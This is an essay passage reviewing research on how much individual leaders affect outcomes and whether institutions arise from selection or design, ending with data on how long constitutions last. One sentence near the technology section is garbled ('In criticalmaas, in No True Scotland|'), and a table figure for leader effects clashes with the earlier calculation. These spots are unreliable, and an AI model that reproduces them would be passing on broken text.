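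The reply about reform is therefore weak for small promises in a working democracy. An election pledge might concern a tax rate or a number of new hospitals, and the party expects to take over a state that can carry it out. But nobody has a comparable record of peaceful attempts to end slavery in a sugar colony or remove a landed upper class. The pledge data are also the wrong comparison under a dictatorship, where the alternative to revolution may be many more years of the same ruler.

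## How much difference does an individual leader make?

One person can shape the course of a revolution even if it fails to achieve its goals. Revolutions are too rare and too varied to measure that person's influence directly, so economists and political scientists have studied other kinds of leaders, such as dictators, elected presidents and kings, as well as a group of failed revolutionaries in exile. Their results suggest that leaders do change outcomes, sometimes a great deal, but that we can seldom tell how much difference a particular leader made.

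### Why a good record proves little

Most praise and blame of leaders comes from comparing results under one leader with results under another. Suppose a country's economy grows by an average of 4 per cent a year during one president's five years in office, and by 2 per cent a year during the next president's five years. Growth in this country varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year, because of harvests, export prices and other things that neither president controls.

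Averaging over five years reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The standard error of each president's average, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is 5 divided by the square root of 5, or about 2.2 points. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is the square root of 2.2² + 2.2², or about 3.2 points. Two equally good presidents would differ by 2 points or more about half the time, so a gap of 2 points isn't good evidence that one was better. Each president would have to rule for fifty years to bring the standard error of the gap down to 1 point, at which a gap of 2 would begin to look convincing.

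Growth also affects who rules, a problem that more years of data would not solve. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) cites research showing that fast growth makes coups less likely and that American presidents win re-election more often in booms. If a leader loses office in a slump, the economy may recover under a successor who did nothing to cause the recovery. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance decides who leads.

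### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken studied leaders' deaths from illness and accidents because the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. They found 57 national leaders who died this way between 1945 and 2000 in countries with enough data. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether growth changed more around these deaths, in either direction, than it usually did in the same countries.

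The variance of the changes in growth when leaders died was about 31 per cent higher than chance would produce. We can use this excess to estimate how much leaders differ. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would give the change between two five-year averages a variance of 2 × 36 ÷ 5, or 14.4. An extra 31 per cent is about 4.5. The dead leader and the successor both contribute to each change, so we attribute half of this, about 2.25, to each. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. After ten years, that would make a country about 16 per cent richer than it would be under an average leader.

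Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so the average change was almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken repeated the test with false dates five and six years before each death and found nothing unusual.

The evidence is only suggestive. Depending on the statistical test, a result this strong would arise by chance between 2 and 6 per cent of the time, and on one of the tests the result weakens when the comparison skips the first two years after the death. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) also argues that a sudden death may disrupt a country whoever takes over, so the measured effect could reflect the disruption rather than a difference between leaders. This is a fair concern about the full sample, but less so for dictators, since growth rose slightly on average after they died.

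Mozambique had one of the sharpest turnarounds. Samora Machel, who had led the guerrilla movement Frelimo against Portuguese rule, became president in 1975, nationalised land and set up a one-party state. Most of the Portuguese settlers fled, and a new insurgency began. Growth averaged minus 7.7 per cent a year until Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, and 2.4 per cent a year afterwards. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, came from the same party but moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels. We cannot be sure how much of the change depended on Machel's death, because his government had already joined the International Monetary Fund in 1984 and some of it might have come even if he had lived.

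### Assassins who hit or missed

After the murder of Abraham Lincoln in 1865, the British politician Benjamin Disraeli said that assassination had never changed the history of the world. Jones and Olken (2009) tested this claim in *Hit or Miss?*. They searched newspaper archives for attacks on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main comparison uses the 251 attacks in which the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb.

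Politics strongly affects whether anyone attacks a leader, but luck largely determines whether the attack succeeds. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather kept him from flying and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed several bystanders. Among leaders who were attacked, those who died and those who survived were similar in age and time in office, and their countries were similar in how democratic they were and whether they were at war.

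When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than when the assassin failed. The difference was 19 points after ten years but had shrunk considerably after twenty. The effects on war were less clear. Killing a leader seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way and, on weaker evidence, to shorten large ones. It did not affect whether new wars began.

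The 13 points measure the difference between successful and failed attempts, so part of the gap could come from autocrats who survived and then cracked down on their opponents. Jones and Olken tried to separate the effect of a leader's death from the effect of a failed attempt by comparing countries that had an attempt with similar countries that did not. They concluded that the deaths mattered more, but this comparison is weaker because attempts do not happen at random. Failed attempts seemed to make democracy slightly less likely, and about three quarters of attempts fail. So although it could matter a great deal whether an attempt succeeded, attempts on average did little to bring democracy closer.

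### Kings who inherited the job

The two studies of deaths don't measure how good the leaders were, and they offer little evidence about the centuries that Carlyle and Spencer were arguing over. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) examines 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. It starts from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded each monarch's intellect and each state's fortunes as good, bad or in between. Able monarchs and successful states went together, but Woods gave both grades, and he may have thought a king clever because his country did well.

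Ottinger and Voigtländer got round this by using inbreeding. Kings mostly inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could harm their children. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins and 25 per cent for the child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, had a coefficient of 25.4 per cent because his more distant ancestors had also married each other. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 per cent, and Spain did well under him.

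Across the reigns with good family records, a monarch one standard deviation more inbred scored about 0.29 standard deviations lower on ability, and the state's territory changed by about 4.7 per cent less favourably during the reign. If inbreeding harmed states only by making their rulers less able, dividing the second figure by the first shows that one standard deviation of ability made a difference of about 16 per cent to a state's territory. The same method gives 14 per cent for the population of its cities. Woods's grades cannot have created the link between inbreeding and lost territory, because borders and family trees do not depend on his opinions.

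The calculation fails if inbreeding coincided with some other cause of decline. For example, dynasties already in trouble might have married their children to cousins for safety, leaving later rulers with both the inbreeding and the trouble. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation, which nobody at the time could have calculated. They found effects at least as large, and no sign that inbreeding affected outcomes through the ruler's strength, lifespan or number of children.

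This is the most convincing study of whether a ruler's ability matters, but its estimated effects are probably too large to apply to revolutionaries. Inheritance gave power to people who could never have won it. Nobody like Carlos II would have become leader of the Chinese Communist Party in 1945, after more than twenty years of splits and war. Revolutionary leaders probably differ less from one another in basic competence than kings did, though they may differ more in what they want.

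### Exiled revolutionaries in America

The revolutions of 1848 and 1849 in the German states failed, and the authorities drove many of their leaders abroad. Several hundred went to the United States, where they became known as the Forty-Eighters. In *Leadership in Social Movements*, Dippel and Heblich (2021) asked whether these men affected how many of their neighbours volunteered for the Union Army in the Civil War. In most studies of social movements, it is hard to tell whether the people at the front influenced others or just happened to be there. The Forty-Eighters had already led a movement in Germany, so we know that they were leaders independently of anything that happened in their American towns.

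Dippel and Heblich traced nearly 500 Forty-Eighters and matched 55 of the towns where they settled with about 200 similar towns in the North. Enlistment was about two thirds higher in the Forty-Eighters' towns, or eight extra recruits for every hundred adult men. Other Germans who arrived in the same years had no such effect.

The main doubt is whether the Forty-Eighters chose towns that were already turning against slavery, which would have sent more volunteers anyway. Dippel and Heblich used passenger lists to address this. Most Forty-Eighters travelled alone and without a fixed destination, and the voyage took about ten weeks, which led many to settle where the people they met on board were going. When Dippel and Heblich used only the part of the settlement pattern they could predict from shipmates' destinations, the effect was about the same size.

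The Forty-Eighters worked through newspapers and gymnastics clubs called Turner societies, which account for about a third of the effect. Enlistment also rose by 60 per cent in the two weeks after one of their speeches, although they may have chosen to speak when public feeling was already strong. This is good evidence that committed organisers can change what their neighbours do. It doesn't show whether the Forty-Eighters changed the outcome of the war, because the study compares towns with each other and the Union Army had more than two million men.

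### Why we rarely know which leaders mattered

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish few leaders' contributions from zero, and many of those few leaders were surprises. They call average growth during a leader's time in office "largely useless" as a measure of the leader's contribution.

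This result is compatible with Jones and Olken's. Suppose leaders' effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and luck has a standard deviation of 5 points a year. In average growth over a five-year term, luck contributes a variance of 25 ÷ 5, or 5, and the leader contributes 1.5², or 2.25. The leader therefore accounts for 2.25 out of 7.25, or 31 per cent, of the variation in five-year records. If a country grows 4 points faster than normal under a president, the best estimate of the president's contribution is 31 per cent of 4, or about 1.2 points. The standard error of that estimate is also about 1.2 points, so the president could easily have contributed nothing, or as much as 3. With dozens of leaders, we can see that their records vary more than luck alone would explain, but we still can't tell which records were due to luck.

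Berry and Fowler test whether leaders' records vary more than they would by chance, without relying on leaders' deaths. They measure how well the leader's identity accounts for a country's results, then shuffle the order in which the leaders served, keeping the length of each term, and measure again. If leaders matter, the real order should fit the results better than the shuffled ones.

In an invented example, a country grows by 5 per cent a year for two years under leader A, then by 1 per cent a year for three years under leader B. Who is in power accounts for all of the variation in growth. If we keep the growth figures in the same order but swap the leaders' terms, so that B rules for the first three years and A for the last two, these false terms still account for 44 per cent of the variation. A researcher who ignored this would credit leaders with a lot of influence even when the terms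 were made up. In Berry and Fowler's data on American cities, shuffled terms of office appeared to explain 61 per cent of the variation in employment, and the actual terms explained no more.

Their results differ greatly by type of leader. National leaders affected economic growth. American state governors affected public finances and crime but not general prosperity, and there was no evidence that mayors affected any of these. Sports coaches clearly mattered. There was little evidence that chief executives affected their companies' performance, but the test often misses effects that account for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Ottinger and Voigtländer regard other studies, some of which use executives' deaths and hospital stays, as convincing evidence that business leaders matter.

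A weak result can also mean that the leaders were all alike. If a company's board only appoints competent people with similar ideas, replacing one with another will change little, even though replacing either with a random member of the public might be a disaster. All these methods measure the difference between leaders who held the job, not how much power the job carries.

### Leaders matter more when nobody can stop them

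In three of the studies, the effect of the leader was large where the leader had a free hand and undetectable where other institutions could say no:

| Study | Few constraints on the leader | Substantial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in office (Jones and Olken) | One standard deviation of leader quality changes growth by 2.1 points a year | No detectable effect on growth |
| Assassinations (Jones and Olken) | A move to democracy is 13 points more likely if the autocrat dies | No change in institutions |
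| Monarchs (Ottinger and Voigtländer) | One standard deviation of ability adds 14 per cent to territory | No detectable effect on territory |

A president who needs a majority in parliament, the courts' agreement and a party's support can carry out only plans that many other people accept, and most of those people would still be there under a different president. But a dictator's good ideas and mistakes both go straight into policy. Jones and Olken found strong effects among autocrats who ruled without political parties and none among autocrats who ruled with them, though these groups contained only nine and fifteen leaders. In England, the link between the monarch's ability and the state's success disappeared after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger.

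Easterly and Pennings disagree, having found that leaders of undemocratic countries were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a measurable effect. Noise explains part of the disagreement. If autocrats have twice the effect on growth, but growth in autocracies is also twice as erratic, the effect of any one autocrat is no easier to detect. Noise does not explain all of it, because Berry and Fowler report that Easterly and Pennings also found that leaders' contributions varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. In their own test, which used all leaders and not only those who died, Berry and Fowler found larger effects in autocracies. The evidence from monarchs points the same way, so it is more likely than not that constraints reduce a leader's influence.

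Revolutionary rulers often face few constraints, since revolutions frequently end in personalist dictatorships. But to change outcomes, a leader also needs officials who can carry out orders. Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders in the poorest countries, and suggest that weak states may have left those rulers little ability to change anything. A revolutionary who has just destroyed the old administration may be similarly limited for some years.

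### Changing history without getting what you want

Most of these studies measure how much leaders change outcomes, not whether the changes are the ones they intended. Suppose four presidents want faster growth. Two raise it by 3 points and two lower it by 3 points. A study of the four would correctly report that leaders matter a great deal, although half got the opposite of what they wanted. Jones and Olken's test squares each change in growth, so Machel's disastrous economic record counts as evidence of influence just as a boom would.

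Several of the best-known revolutionaries in their data had a large influence of this unwanted kind. Growth in China averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after his death. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake Britain in industry, and it led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. He launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly to stop the party from returning to capitalism. Within about two years of his death, Deng Xiaoping was in charge and had begun to introduce markets. The damage from the Cultural Revolution made it easier for Deng to win support for the change.

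Khomeini probably prolonged the war with Iraq. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of the land it had lost, but Khomeini wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein and kept fighting. He accepted a ceasefire in 1988, comparing the decision to drinking poison, and Saddam stayed in power until the American invasion of 2003. A different supreme leader might well have made peace years earlier, so Khomeini's decision to fight on may have led to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

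Some of the evidence does support the view that leaders steer outcomes. Most kings wanted more territory, and abler kings gained it while fighting fewer foreign wars and winning more of their battles. Autocrats generally want to keep their system of rule, and it was more likely to last when they survived an assassin's attack than when they died. These aims are much narrower than remaking a society, and both kinds of ruler already had a working state to help them pursue their aims.

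No state backed the Forty-Eighters, but they too got what they campaigned for in America. Their neighbours joined the Union army, and the Union abolished slavery. They had earlier failed to create a free and united German republic. Germany did unite in 1871, but as an empire under Wilhelm I of Prussia, who as a prince had commanded the troops that crushed the last of their uprisings in 1849.

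## Do institutions come from selection rather than from anyone's design?

Leaders often change a country without getting what they wanted, so their intentions cannot fully explain the institutions that result. Another explanation is selection, in which some institutions become common because they survive, spread or get copied more than others, whatever anyone intended. Selection has probably shaped many firms, communes and states. But people usually chose the competing rules for a purpose, and selection is often too slow to explain changes that took only a few decades.

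### Order that nobody planned

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), argued that nations come upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He gave the examples of the first person to claim a field and leave it to his heirs, who did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, and the first person to follow a leader, who did not foresee that later rulers would use his example to justify taking his property.

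Ferguson distrusted stories about great founders, such as Romulus in Rome and Lycurgus in Sparta. Educated people in his century complained about their institutions but still could not break with custom, and he saw no reason to think that early peoples had been more willing to adopt a lawgiver's scheme. He thought the founders had probably led people who already wanted the same institutions, and that later generations credited them with inventing practices already in use. His argument is a good reason to doubt the stories, though no reliable records of either man exist to test it.

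Ferguson also claimed, wrongly, that nations never copy a government from a plan. Twenty years after his book appeared, an American convention wrote the constitution that took effect in 1789, and Japan's drafters borrowed heavily from Prussia's constitution for their own of 1889.

The economist Friedrich Hayek revived the argument in the twentieth century. He titled a 1967 essay *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*, and Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson* traces his "spontaneous order" to Ferguson's sentence. Hayek argued that languages, money and markets do not fit the old division between natural and artificial, because people made them but nobody planned them. In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952) he gave the example of a footpath across rough country. Each walker looks for the easiest way through. The first walkers leave one route slightly easier than the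 rest, others follow it, and eventually they wear a clear path that nobody set out to make.

Hayek also argued that groups that happened to follow useful rules of conduct, such as respect for property and contracts, prospered, grew and attracted imitators. He concluded that inherited rules can contain knowledge that no living person could explain, and that reformers should therefore be slow to replace them. The footpath does not support this conclusion, because it formed without any competition between groups. An institution can be unplanned without ever having been tested against alternatives. There is also evidence that designed reforms can work better than inherited rules.

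### Firms that survive without knowing why

The American economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms cannot know which action will bring the most profit, because any action could turn out in many different ways. He was objecting to economists of the 1940s, who usually assumed that firms choose the most profitable action. A firm can survive without knowing which action that is. It stays open if it makes some profit, whether through skill or luck, and closes if it keeps losing money.

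Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course.

He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and all employers tell a researcher that they have not adjusted their workforces. Firms that already used less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labour, although no individual firm has changed.

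Alchian thought that firms copy successful rivals rather than act at random, though they often don't know which habits made those rivals successful. A poor copy sometimes turns out better than the original. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

Long survival can be luck too. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing. We can therefore learn little from the age of a firm or government until we know how many similar ones started.

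The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman built a research programme on similar ideas, beginning with *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations find it hard to change because they have already paid for particular equipment and trained staff to use it, their managers defend their own departments, and customers and regulators expect them to carry on as before. Much of the change in an industry therefore comes from old organisations closing and different ones opening. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) added that an organisation that tries to change its core features becomes more likely to fail, at least for a while.

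Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this in *Resetting the Clock* (1993) using records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. Newspapers that made major changes were at first more likely to close, and the added risk was greater for older newspapers. Some may have changed because they were already in trouble, so the changes may not have caused all the extra closures.

### What selection needs

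Selection among institutions requires three things:

- Variation. Different groups follow different rules.
- Retention. Groups keep their rules, or pass them on accurately, for long enough that the differences have an effect.
- Differing survival or copying. Groups with one rule last longer, or attract more imitators, because of that rule.

*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of the "gangs" that lobster fishers form, illustrates the third condition. If one gang's boats carry radio antennas, neighbouring gangs can see and copy them. Those gangs cannot see a good bookkeeping system, but it could still become common if gangs without one tended to fail.

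To see how much a small difference in survival can do, suppose that fifty organisations follow each of two rules. Each year 2 per cent of those with the first rule dissolve, compared with 6 per cent of those with the second. On average, these numbers will remain:

| Years | First rule | Second rule | First rule's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 40.9 | 26.9 | 60% |
| 25 | 30.2 | 10.6 | 74% |
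| 50 | 18.2 | 2.3 | 89% |

After fifty years, about 89 per cent of the surviving organisations follow the first rule, though nobody chose that result and no organisation changed its rule. Someone who saw only the survivors might conclude that most founders had understood the first rule's advantages, when only half of them had adopted it.

This result depends on organisations keeping their rules. If one organisation in ten switched to the other rule each year for unrelated reasons, the first rule's share would settle at about 55 per cent. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) describes a similar objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. He argues that people combine what they learn from many others with what they find out for themselves, so customs have no clear line of descent and people do not copy them faithfully enough for selection to have much effect. His objection is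 stronger for habits than for written constitutions and company rules, which new members can read.

### Communes and clans

American communes come close to the worked example, because many started in the same country and period and most soon dissolved. In *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 nineteenth-century communes. Twenty years after their founding, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk had been constant, about 5 per cent of the remaining religious communes and 13 per cent of the remaining secular ones would have dissolved each year.

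In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Eric Bressler compared how long 83 communes lasted with the demands they made on their members, such as giving up alcohol or avoiding outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but stricter secular communes did not. One explanation is that strict demands keep out people who are not committed, and that members accept such demands more readily when they believe the demands are sacred. Religious communes may also have outlasted secular ones partly because they attracted more committed people from the start.

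These rules came from people rather than from selection. Ann Lee, who led the first Shakers to America, taught them to be celibate, and their strict communities were among the longest-lived. But celibate communities need converts, and the movement shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. A rule can help the communities that adopt it survive without becoming common in the wider society.

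Highland New Guinea offers a test over a longer period. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) collected ethnographers' records of how often clans there died out. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the rates for different peoples ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. A clan typically ended when it lost a war and its members scattered to relatives in other clans.

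We can use these rates to estimate how fast a helpful custom could spread. Suppose one clan in ten has a custom that fully protects it from dying out, 16.7 per cent of the other clans die out each generation, and the surviving clans divide to replace them. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.833, or 1.2, each generation. For the custom to spread from one clan in ten to nine in ten, the ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. This takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. If the custom only halves the risk, it takes about 1,150 years.

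Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way, so the process cannot explain faster changes. The underlying rate is uncertain, since *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives their figure as 10 per cent every 25 years. At that rate, even a custom that gave complete protection would take a little over 1,000 years to spread as far.

Some customs last long enough for selection to spread them. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* cites estimates for 48 cultural traits in other language families, with a median of 2.9 changes per 10,000 years, or about one change every 3,400 years. But Richerson and Boyd, who co-wrote the New Guinea study, later noted with Henrich (2003) that its records contained little information about which customs had helped clans to win. The study therefore measured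 how fast selection could work but did not show that selection had spread any particular custom.

Richerson and his co-authors found a clearer case in southern Sudan. The Nuer's marriage payment customs supported larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka, so the Nuer could send more men to fight. They expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and absorbed many of the people they defeated. Conquest on this scale can spread a custom much faster than the disappearance of small clans.

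### War and the territorial state

Historians have used the same reasoning to explain why nearly everybody now lives in a state with a central government and fixed borders. Charles Tilly, in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975), counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. If the losses had come at a steady rate, about 0.75 per cent of the units would have disappeared each year. The median rate for the New Guinea clans is almost the same, at 0.73 per cent a year.

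Tilly summed up his explanation as "war made the state, and the state made war." A ruler who wanted to fight needed money for soldiers. To raise it, he needed tax collectors, who needed records and courts to back them up. Each ruler was trying to win the next war, but together their efforts produced permanent bureaucracies that few of them had planned. Rulers who could not raise enough money risked losing their territory to those who could.

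Poland fits the selection account well. From 1652 a single deputy could halt the Polish parliament, which made it very hard to raise taxes for an army. By the late eighteenth century Poland had far fewer soldiers than Russia, Prussia or Austria. Its reformers understood the problem and ended the veto in a new constitution in 1791, but Russia invaded the next year, before the change had time to work. By 1795 the three neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves.

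The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1994) argues in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* that trade and diplomacy mattered more than war in deciding which kind of state prevailed. He compared kingdoms such as France with two rivals, the city-states of Italy and the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns. Venice stayed independent until 1797, so a city-state could survive war. A king could impose common coins and courts, and could make his towns keep a treaty. The Hanseatic League had no authority that could bind its members, so foreign rulers had less reason to trust its promises. Kings preferred to deal with other territorial rulers, and some towns left the League for a prince's protection. The League held its last general assembly in 1669.

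In Spruyt's account, much of the selection came from people's deliberate choices about whom to recognise, join or copy. Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) casts further doubt on the importance of war. Using yearly data on European states from 1100 to 1790, he found that small states continued to thrive long after changes in warfare had supposedly made them obsolete, especially where towns were rich.

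Small states did not disappear at a steady rate, either. Germany had roughly 300 territories in 1789 and 39 states in 1815, largely because Napoleon and the princes of the larger German states abolished the rest. Competition may have made small states vulnerable, but a few people's decisions strongly affected when they disappeared and who acquired them.

### Competition and new technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own course and reshapes society. Many historians reject it because they can show people arguing over each invention and choosing among alternatives. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has since worked on AI governance, tried to reconcile the two positions in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). His theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism, holds that people make real choices but that economic and military competition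 limits which choices can last.

A group adopts a technology and the institutions needed to use it, and becomes richer or stronger. Its rivals can then copy the technology, find something equally good, or fall behind and risk losing their markets or their independence. Eventually most of the surviving groups have the technology, including groups whose members disliked it.

Scale is the condition Dafoe stresses most. A single firm or government may refuse a technology for many years, so a historian who studies one decision will find plenty of freedom. Individual refusals matter much less across many competing states and several generations. The mechanism also requires a technology that brings a real advantage, and serious competition, because a state without strong rivals can keep arrangements that a threatened state would have to give up.

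Japan, one of Dafoe's cases, illustrates these conditions. After 1600 its military government unified the country and restricted foreign contact, and the Japanese made fewer and fewer guns. This was safe for two centuries because no rival threatened them, until American warships arrived in 1853. The reforms of the Meiji Restoration followed.

But countries respond differently to foreign pressure. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state when Qing China failed, and they point to what each country's elite believed. China had faced Western attacks since 1839, longer than Japan had, but Japan defeated it in 1895 and the Qing dynasty fell in 1912. Leaders' beliefs and actions helped determine which of the two countries adapted in time, although over seventy years the outcome looks like selection.

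The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument in *No One Rules The World*. He writes that, so far, technologies have mostly appeared whenever somebody somewhere wanted them enough, whatever everyone else thought. When he describes an unwelcome future, audiences often reply that the public would revolt. He answers that large numbers of people find it hard to act together even when they agree. Governments have sometimes acted together, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but substitutes were becoming available. Fears of gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand increasing control to AI systems, rest on similar reasoning.

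Determinism may look more convincing than it should because we know best the technologies that won. In criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*|

One essay on premodern societies collects cases in which technology took surprisingly different paths, and concludes that more paths were open than we tend to assume. These cases are evidence against strict determinism, but weaker evidence against Dafoe's version, since many premodern societies had little contact with rivals who might have forced them to change.

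### Benefits that explain nothing

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster attacked a common mistake in explanations of this kind, in which a writer notices that an institution benefits some group and concludes that it exists because of the benefit. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and later work, Elster set out what such an explanation must show. The institution must have an effect that benefits the group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it, and the group must not recognise that the institution causes it. The benefit must also help to keep the institution going, by a causal chain that runs through the group.

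Writers usually omit the last step. Suppose workers in a factory town quarrel over religion, and the owners pay lower wages because the workers never unite. The quarrel helps the owners, but it may have started centuries before the factory and might continue if the factory closed. To explain the quarrel by its benefit to the owners, we would need to show, for example, that towns with united workers lost their factories and shrank. If the owners had deliberately stirred up the quarrel, the explanation would be design rather than selection.

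Hayek's account of property and contract rests on weak evidence, because he seldom identified the groups that followed other rules or showed that they declined for that reason. Sosis has better evidence, since he counted the communes that failed. Tilly cites states that disappeared, but many differed from the survivors in size, wealth and location as well as in their institutions.

### Harmful rules that last

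Selection can leave a harmful institution in place for centuries, so an institution's age is not reliable evidence of its value. Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and crippled girls in every generation. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why the practice lasted in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). Families believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband, so no family could safely stop alone, even if every family wanted all of them to stop.

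Reformers solved this problem by persuading families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one northern county, nearly all the women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of the girls born after 1919 did. People changed the custom on purpose once they had a way to act together, and the slow extinction of groups that kept it cannot explain a change that took only about thirty years.

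Isolation can also protect harmful changes. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* models how a society loses skills when it has too few people to learn from, and applies the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia thousands of years ago. Most learners copy an expert imperfectly. In a large population a few will still match or surpass the expert, but in a small one there may be nobody who does, and the skill declines with each generation.

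In *Cultural Network Structure*, Hanson lists conditions for healthy selection among cultures, including enough variety, strong enough pressure and slow enough change within each culture. Tasmania had little outside pressure. Footbinding persisted for a different reason, because a family that abandoned it alone would have been worse off, however much the whole society would have gained from ending it.

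### Who supplies the alternatives

Selection can only act on rules that people have tried, and leaders often decide what to try. Japan's leaders after 1868 modelled their navy on Britain's and their army first on France's and then on Germany's. Foreign competition gave them a reason to copy other countries but did not determine which ones they copied.

This kind of choice is also common outside governments. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) reviewed the evidence that groups with cooperative norms outcompete others. He accepts that cultural groups compete, but finds that people also evaluate their norms and redesign them to suit their own interests. Since a person's welfare often depends on the group's, self-interested people may design rules that benefit the whole group, especially during a conflict. Such rules would look like products of group selection even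 if no group had been outcompeted.

Founders' choices can cancel a rule's advantage in survival. Suppose the yearly rates of dissolution in the worked example stay at 2 and 6 per cent, but somebody founds a new organisation whenever an old one dissolves. If founders choose the two rules equally often, the first rule's share eventually settles at 75 per cent, because its organisations last three times as long. If founders choose the second rule three times as often as the first, the share settles at 50 per cent.

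Founders matter even more when there are few organisations and little time. If only one organisation follows each rule, there is a 66 per cent chance that both organisations will still exist after five years. In that case, selection will have removed neither rule, and the mix will still be the one the founders chose.

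## When do deliberately designed institutions last and work as intended?

Most designed institutions do not last long, and those that do usually change a great deal. Written constitutions are the clearest cases, because each has a known drafting date and a text that records at least some of what its drafters wanted. Half of them last less than about twenty years. Foreign armies have also imposed institutions on many countries they defeated, but few of these turned out as well as those in West Germany and Japan, which are famous partly because such successes are rare.

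### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19 per cent reach 50. Western European constitutions typically lasted 32 years, compared with 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

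Elkins and colleagues count a change as a replacement when politicians ignore the old constitution's amendment procedure. By this rule the American constitution of 1789 replaced the Articles of Confederation. A replacement often keeps much of the old design. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 between constitutions before and after an amendment.

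A constitution can also outlast its makers' purpose. Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote Chile's 1980 constitution to make its rule permanent. Chile returned to democracy ten years later under the same constitution. Chileans have since amended it heavily and rejected two proposed replacements.

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of constitutions to a president or other executive who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can obey the limits, get them amended or reinterpreted, or replace the constitution. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted another term got an amendment instead, and their constitutions survived. Defeat in war, coups and moves towards dictatorship make replacement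 more likely, though more than half of constitutions survive even major shocks.

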